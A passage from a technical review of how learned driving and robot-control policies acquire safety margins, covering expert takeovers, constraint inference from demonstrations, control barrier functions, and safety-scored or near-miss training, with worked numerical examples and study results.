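In the comparison, a trigger counts as premature if it first fires more than two seconds before a collision, and as unnecessary if the episode has no collision. But a driver who keeps a safety margin often acts more than two seconds before a possible collision. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a takeover 0.72 s before impact begins only about 7 m away. Some of the earlier triggers may have come at the right time to demonstrate how to restore a comfortable gap.

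This trigger can miss unsafe following distances, such as a car driving 12 m behind another at a steady 30 m/s. The simulation projects the current motion of other vehicles forward, so it predicts no collision and the expert never takes over. Labels from the moments before crashes help only if the tailgating ends in a crash. They could teach the policy to brake a second or two earlier for a visible vehicle, but are unlikely to teach it to slow down for a parked van when nobody is in sight.

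The study's only direct measure of margin is how often cars came close to contact. Among moments with a time to collision of 2 s or less, the share at 0.1 s or less fell by 45% after training. A policy could achieve that by braking slightly sooner in emergencies while following other cars as closely as before.

### Could people supervise this way?

A person with a one-second reaction time can't carry out a takeover that has to begin 0.72 s before impact. The program, which reacts almost instantly, still collided with the triggering vehicle in 11.1% of cases. On a real road, supervisors would have to step in earlier or accept far more crashes. Kelly and colleagues reduced the danger by simulating the obstacles and keeping a safety driver in the car, but that isn't possible for every task.

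The handover can also take time. *I3L* (2026), a system for teaching mobile robots, lets a person take control of a real robot arm immediately by touching a hand controller. It also describes a handover that blends from the policy's command to the person's over two seconds, which would be far too slow for the truck.

Constant supervision takes a lot of human effort, so some methods have the robot ask for help. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when a state is unfamiliar or when it estimates that the task is likely to fail. This saves effort if the estimates are accurate. But a thin safety margin may trigger neither condition, because a robot that habitually grips a cup with almost no force to spare is in a familiar state and usually succeeds.

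Human supervisors may also overlook a weak grip on the cup. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people tend to step in when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as a precise insertion, and to hand back control once it is through. Its method gives these interventions extra weight in training. This teaches the difficult step efficiently, but supervisors have no reason to step in over a weak grip until the cup slips.

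Work by Hu, Liu and their colleagues showed that takeover data can improve the performance of real robot arms. Zhao and colleagues tested a robot on a task in which it picks up a cable, passes it between grippers and plugs it into a board that has moved. Their timed takeovers led to more successful insertions than human-gated takeovers or full demonstrations with the same number of expert actions. Like the earlier robot studies, this one reports success rates but no figures for force.

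Supervisors also differ in when they intervene. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues found that an overly eager supervisor had to supply more actions, while an overly passive one taught the policy little. In a racing game, a supervisor that judged similar states inconsistently limited performance even when more data was added. The delay ratings collected by Zhu and colleagues partly address this problem. When they replaced the supervisors' own ratings with much rougher ones, their method's failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58%, still below HG-DAgger's 85%.

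A programmed expert doesn't tire or react slowly, but it may know things that the learner can't observe. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is why TakeVLA's average time to collision stopped improving after the first round. Like Nguyen and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues limited their expert to information about road users within the learner's view. The limited expert had a success rate of 82%, compared with 92% for the unrestricted program it was based on, but removing the limit lowered the learner's success rate by 2.9 percentage points.

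Also, programmers chose the expert's margins in these two driving studies, so the results can't show whether a policy learns the margins that people keep. Testing that would require human supervisors to take over whenever the gap fell below the one they would keep themselves, even when they expected no collision. Researchers could then compare the policy's headways with the supervisors'.

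## Inferring or rewarding the margin

When the expert is a program, the learner can only acquire margins that a programmer chose. Human demonstrations could supply the margins instead if a learning method inferred what the expert was avoiding, rather than only copying the expert's actions. Other researchers skip this inference by defining a penalty for danger themselves and training the policy to keep it low.

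### Inferring a limit from routes nobody takes

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for hard constraints, which are rules that forbid certain states or actions outright. They argue that a simple reward with a few such rules often describes an expert better than a complicated reward does. They assume that the reward r is known, for example that shorter routes are better, and that an expert chooses a route τ with probability

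P(τ | C) = exp(r(τ)) / Z(C)

if the route obeys the constraints C, and never chooses it otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of exp(r) over all the routes that C allows. The constraints don't change the reward of a demonstrated route, so the demonstrations become more probable only when Z(C) gets smaller. The best constraint is therefore the one that forbids the routes an expert should have found most attractive but never took.

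Suppose a driver can pass a wall at 0.5 m, 1 m or 2 m, with rewards of 0, −0.5 and −1 because the wider routes are longer. With no constraints, the driver takes the widest route 19% of the time, so the chance that ten demonstrations all take it is about 1 in 20 million. The algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. It first forbids the 0.5 m route, which raises the probability of the widest route to 38%, and then the 1 m route, which raises it to 100%.

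Forbidding another route that no demonstrator took never makes the demonstrations less likely, so the algorithm needs something to stop it from adding constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual remedy, a penalty that grows with the size of the constraint set.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people moving around an obstacle. The constraints it infers depend heavily on the assumed reward. If the reward already included a strong dislike of walls, the widest route would be likely anyway, so the algorithm would be unlikely to forbid the others.

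### From a limit to a rule for slowing down

A limit alone doesn't tell a car when to start braking for it. Control engineers often use a control barrier function for this, a function h of the state x that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. In every safe state, some action u must satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −κ h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes when the system takes action u, with f and g describing the dynamics. The constant κ sets how fast h may fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as the system approaches the edge. For a slow robot that can change speed almost instantly, let h be its distance from a wall minus 0.5 m, and let κ be 1 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 m/s from 2.5 m away and 0.5 m/s from 1 m away, and it must stop at 0.5 m. For a car, h also has to depend on speed, because braking takes time.

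Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn the barrier function h from an expert's safe trajectories for a system with known dynamics. The function must be smooth, clearly positive in the states the expert visited, and negative in a layer of states just outside them. The expert's own actions must also satisfy the barrier inequality.

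These conditions apply only at sampled states, so the guarantee between them relies on the smoothness of h. If h changes by at most 1 per metre and every safe state lies within 0.1 m of a recorded one, a value of at least 0.1 at each recorded state keeps h from going negative between them. A region that the expert seldom visited may have too few samples for this. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to allow for errors in the dynamics and sensors, and applies it to learning safe control from camera images in CARLA. Its guarantee also depends on how densely the data cover the space.

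The states in the "unsafe" layer are labeled unsafe only because the expert never visited them. If a driver always stays 2 m from a wall, the learned boundary will lie near 2 m, even though the danger begins much closer to the wall. The policy then keeps the driver's buffer, but treats it as a hard constraint.

### Three explanations for two metres

Suppose every recorded driver passes a long wall at 2 m. They may be obeying a hard limit at 2 m. The limit may instead be 0.5 m, and the drivers may be cautious people who take another 1.5 m whenever there is room but don't mind giving it up. Or there may be no limit, only a dislike of the wall that grows as it gets closer. For this last case, let passing at distance d have a cost of

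4/d + d

where the first term is the dislike and the second is the effort of moving over. The cost is lowest at 2 m, where it is 4.

All three explanations fit the recordings equally well, but they call for different actions when roadworks take away the room.

| Situation | Hard limit at 2 m | Limit at 0.5 m, cautious driver | Growing dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of room | passes at 2 m | passes at 2 m | passes at 2 m |
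| 1 m of room, no other route | stops | drives through | drives through if arriving is worth more than 5 |
| 1 m of room, detour costing 4.5 | takes the detour | drives through | takes the detour |
| 0.4 m of room, no other route | stops | stops | drives through if arriving is worth more than 10.4 |

A policy that wrongly treats 2 m as the minimum clearance will block the road when there is less room. If it instead wrongly treats smaller clearances as merely less desirable, it may pass with only 0.4 m of clearance where the drivers would have stopped.

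No number of recordings from wide roads can settle the question. Scobee and Sastry's method would favour the limit at 2 m, because forbidding every closer route makes the recordings most probable. A heavier penalty on constraints would make it forbid less, but either preference would come from the method rather than from the drivers.

Recordings from narrow roads would distinguish between the explanations, especially if the road's width and how long the detour took varied. Changing what the driver stands to gain also helps. In the Swedish left-turn experiment, drivers accepted shorter gaps when they imagined being late, so their usual gap can't have been a hard limit, though a method trained only on the ordinary runs could easily have inferred one. Recovery data would help less, because all three kinds of driver may steer back to 2 m if a disturbance pushes them closer to the wall on a wide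 road.

The method must also be able to express the true explanation. The reward used for the tailgating agents of Siebinga and colleagues did not account for closing speed, so no choice of weights could have made it penalize approaching too fast.

### Learning from familiar and unwanted behaviour

In *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) don't try to identify the constraints, because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state s comes from the demonstrations. The policy receives the ordinary task reward in familiar states and log φ(s) in unfamiliar ones, which is −0.7 when the probability is 50% and −4.6 when it is 1%. This encourages a policy that has strayed to return to familiar states, even though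 no demonstration shows how. Training also lowers the estimated value of an unfamiliar state if it exceeds the value of a similar demonstrated one.

Each method received 40 demonstrations by people using a keyboard and practised in simulation. The table shows the average reward for the task, followed by the average penalty for safety violations. VICRL is an earlier method that infers a probability distribution over possible constraints.

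| Driver | Circle task | Goal task | Button task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.3 / 0 | 11.4 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Reward only, no safety | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 |
| VICRL | 26.3 / 5.5 | 21.9 / 63.0 | −14.1 / 34.7 |
| SafeQIL | 27.1 / 29.3 | 5.3 / 34.2 | −3.8 / 70.1 |

Constraint inference worked well on the circle task, where the only constraint is a boundary. On the goal task, where a robot must navigate among several obstacles, the constraint-inference method VICRL caused more violations than a policy that ignored safety. On the button task, VICRL had the fewest violations of the learned policies shown, but it failed at the task itself. SafeQIL did less badly there, but its reward was also negative.

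The people did useful work without violations, and no learned policy came close to matching that combination. The improvement may not have come from the cap on the value of unfamiliar states. Removing the cap slightly lowered the average cost on the goal task, from 34.2 to 29.0, but made it vary far more across the three training runs.

Examples of bad behaviour can supply some of the information that safe demonstrations leave out. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts from 50 trajectories that break a safety rule and 200 unlabelled ones, some good and some bad. It draws a group from each set and trains a network to give the unsafe group a higher total penalty, so nobody has to mark which moments were dangerous. If half of the unlabelled trajectories are good, a group of five contains at least one good trajectory 97% of the time, so the group drawn from the unsafe set is usually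 the less safe of the two.

The policy then clones the unlabelled trajectories, weighting each by exp(−cost/β), where β is a constant. With β = 1, a trajectory with a learned cost of 3 counts 5% as much as one with a cost of 0. On simulated tasks with speed limits and hazards, Burnwal and colleagues report median safety 3.7 times better than that of the best competing method.

People can label a drive as unwanted even if it doesn't end in a crash, and Burnwal and colleagues give driving too close to other vehicles as an example. This makes the method one of the few that could learn that tailgating is a mistake. But if the unwanted drives pass a wall at 0.3 m and all the others pass it at 2 m, the labels don't show whether 1 m is acceptable.

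### Adding a safety score to imitation

If designers already know that collisions are bad, they don't need to infer it from demonstrations. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), from the self-driving company Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards, using over 100,000 miles of recorded urban driving. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the most difficult scenarios, the combined method reduced failures by more than 38%.

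Shang and colleagues, who objected that imitation losses treat late and early braking alike, put a safety score into the training target itself. Their planner, DriveDPO, chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving. For each path a, the target probability is proportional to

Sim(a)^w₁ × PDMS(a)^w₂

Sim measures how close the path is to the one the human took, PDMS is the total score on the NAVSIM benchmark, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. A path that causes a collision has a PDMS of 0, so its target probability is 0 however closely it follows the human's.

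A second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that researchers first used to tune language models. The planner proposes several paths, and training compares the best one, a⁺, with a rejected one, a⁻:

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(a⁺)/π_ref(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π_ref(a⁻)) ] )

Here π_ref is a fixed copy of the policy, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability from the rejected path to the preferred one. Shang and colleagues found that rejecting the worst path made the choice too easy, so they instead reject a path with a low safety score that lies close to the human's path or to the preferred one. This targets mistakes such as braking like the human but a metre too late.

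DriveDPO scored 90.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, about two points more than the best earlier planners. However, the benchmark's score was also part of its training target, so the result shows that the planner learned to score well, which may not mean that it keeps a larger margin. The formula for the score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the road, EP for progress and C for comfort. Because the time-to-collision (TTC) part is only a pass or a fail, a planner gains nothing by keeping more time than it needs to pass, but it does gain if using up that time gets it further along the road.

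The scoring favors faster driving than the human drivers chose. They scored 94.8 overall, with full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision (TTC), but 87.5 for progress. They lost almost all of the remaining 5.2 points for driving too slowly. PDM-Closed, the planner that picks paths by hand-written criteria, scored higher than the humans for progress, at 89.9, but only 86.9 for TTC.

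A reward also needs training situations in which it makes a difference, and the reward-tuned planner that did badly in the cut-in tests probably trained without other road users it could hit. Results can be good when the training scenes are richer. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training of an existing driving policy cut its collision rate by 45.5% in a company's closed-loop simulator. It also reports about 200 km of driving on real roads without a takeover by the safety driver. That distance is too short to be strong evidence of safety, since a policy that needed a takeover every 67 km on average would have a 5% chance of the same result.

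### Pricing what might happen next

*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley et al., 2026) trains a network to assign a cost to each path the car could physically follow. The human's path must cost less than every alternative, and the required gap grows with the alternative's distance from the human's path and jumps if the alternative hits something or leaves the road. A path that is half a metre from the human's but hits a cyclist can therefore cost far more than a safe path two metres away.

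The network predicts several ways the traffic might develop and gives each path a cost under each prediction. The planner uses the highest of these costs for the first part of the plan and their probability-weighted average for the rest.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a car in the next lane will cut in. Keeping speed carries a penalty of 10 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, while easing off carries a penalty of 1 either way. Keeping speed has the lower average penalty, 0.5, but its worst case is 10, so the planner eases off before the other car has moved. It does so because of a rule its designers chose, whether or not the human drivers would have slowed down. The rule can't help with a child hidden behind a parked van, because the predicted futures include only road users that the planner's car has already detected.

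Without further tuning, the planner had fewer collisions than SparseDrive and Alpamayo on recordings of real driving. Abouelazm and colleagues do not report how close it came to other vehicles.

In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give their planner examples of driving mistakes and their consequences. They let partly trained policies drive in simulation and add scripted disturbances to the controls, then let the mistakes play out. An expert labels every state with the action it would have taken and an estimate of how well the drive would go from there. These examples resemble the labelled crashes in RoG-DAgger, except that the drivers making the mistakes are deliberately worse than the expert and needn't be the policy being trained.

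A network called a world model learns from these data to predict the results of a sequence of actions, including the probability of a collision. The planner simulates many sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted reward after subtracting a penalty for collision risk. If the penalty were proportional to the risk and reached 10 units when a collision was certain, a 4% risk would carry a penalty of 0.4, and the planner would take that risk for a gain of 0.5. The penalty therefore determines how much margin the planner keeps.

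Qu and colleagues also train the network so that harder braking never raises the predicted risk. This makes sense when an obstacle is ahead, but it could make the planner underestimate the danger of braking hard when another car is close behind.

SAFER completed 95% of its routes on average in the CARLA simulator, the most of any method compared. In another simulator, MetaDrive, it earned the highest rewards in both ordinary and dangerous traffic. These results provide little evidence about human margins, because the expert in CARLA was a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a hand-designed reward.

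### What near misses teach

Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) describes the rarity of dangerous events as a central obstacle to making self-driving cars safe. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, an announcement of a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, reports that near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulation.

The researchers trained a vehicle's driving software on both and report a 90% improvement in its safety performance at Mcity, the university's test track. A second notice, from the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, adds that their system generates near misses in simulation and prioritizes them in training. Neither announcement defines the 90%. It could be a drop in the crash rate or a change in a combined score, so it can't be compared with the collision figures from other studies.

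The margin a policy learns from a near miss depends on how training scores it. If a pass with 10 cm to spare counts as a success because nobody was hurt, the policy learns that 10 cm is enough, whereas scoring it as a failure teaches the policy to stay further away. In the announcement, Mcity director Henry Liu describes a near miss as a case in which the vehicle got through successfully, but he also speaks of bundling near misses with failures.

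*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) trained the same starting policy on different sets of scenarios and then tested each version in the same scene. The version trained with the smallest margins accepted a narrow gap and hit another vehicle, while another version slowed down earlier and got through. The paper doesn't claim that the small margins caused the crash, because this is a single scene and the scenarios with the smallest margins also had the densest traffic.

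Training on dangerous encounters can reduce crashes without making a driving policy overly cautious. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), other vehicles tried to cause crashes during training, which favoured attacks the policy could still learn from. Training this way instead of on replayed traffic lowered the crash rate from 18.65% to 11.80% and raised the share of the route completed from 73.7% to 79.3%.

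Few of these studies measure the margin itself, but *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021) does. During training, a set of rules intervened whenever the policy was about to do something dangerous. When tested with the rules switched off, the policy had a shortest headway of 1.69 s, compared with 1.53 s for a policy trained without them. At 30 m/s, the difference is about 5 m.

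Success rates don't always reflect such differences. *Transformer-based human-motion forecasting coupled with safe reinforcement learning for telepresence robot co-navigation* describes a robot that moved among people. When its developers removed the part of its training that focused on the worst outcomes, it had more near misses but reached its goal about as often.

### Caution without demonstrations

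*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving policy without imitating human drivers. In the first stage, copies of one policy controlled all the moving cars in a simulator that represented scenes with boxes and lines instead of images, and practised against each other for 2.4 billion km. In the second stage, a network that takes camera images as input learned to reproduce the first policy's choices, using about 51 hours of recorded images. Training ignored what the human driver had done in those recordings.

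On 88 scenes from the HUGSIM benchmark, the camera policy scored 0.490, compared with 0.360 for LTF, the best ordinary imitation planner in the comparison, and 0.452 for ECO, which builds on imitation with further training. Xiong and colleagues redefined three parts of the score, including TTC, to judge the path a car drove instead of the path it planned, so their figures aren't directly comparable with scores under the original rules.

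In the hardest group of scenes, ECO did better, with 0.255 against 0.150. Some vehicles in these scenes drive straight at the policy's car, and Xiong and colleagues say their policy responded cautiously and often failed to finish the route. The simulator-trained policy from the first stage showed the same pattern, scoring 0.83 out of 1 for TTC in these scenes but completing only 24% of the route on average, compared with 84% in the easy scenes. Some of these scenes begin in positions so implausible that stopping may have been the best choice, so not all of the lost distance is evidence of too much caution.

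The results show that a policy can learn to avoid collisions in traffic without demonstrations, and it may also learn to keep roughly human distances. Xiong and colleagues compared the first policy with recorded human driving on a standard measure of realism, whose components include collisions, TTC and the distance to the nearest object. On that group of components, the policy scored 1.00 out of 1 among replayed cars and 0.89 when it controlled several cars at once. Its speeds and accelerations were much less human, with scores of 0.48 and 0.51. However, the motorway simulations with cloned drivers showed that typical distances can look human even when the rare, dangerous ones do not.

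Other drivers expect a car to brake and pull away roughly as people do, and a car that slows down for no visible reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Self-play can't teach a policy to allow for those expectations, because every other driver in the simulator is a copy of the policy. If the copies are more predictable than people, the policy may also learn gaps that are too short for real traffic.

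In self-play, the size of the margin depends on the reward. Xiong and colleagues assigned each simulated car a random collision penalty of up to 3 points, compared with a reward of 1 point for reaching a goal, and gave the policy that penalty as an input. An engineer can therefore make the trained policy more or less cautious by changing that input.

Even the highest penalty may be too low to make the car slow down for a parked van. Slowing from 13 to 8 m/s for 30 m takes about 1.4 s longer. Training reduced the value of future rewards by 1% for every tenth of a second, so the delay takes about 0.13 points off the reward for a goal that the car is about to reach. At 3 points per collision, slowing down increases the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of hitting someone by more than 4 percentage points. This rough calculation leaves out the smaller parts of the reward, but on most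 streets the chance that a child runs out from behind a particular van is far below 4%.

In any case, the policy may have had no reason to learn the slowdown. It had little practice with pedestrians and cyclists, and during self-play it received the positions of nearby road users directly. If those positions included people a camera couldn't see, the policy didn't need to slow down for what might be behind a van.
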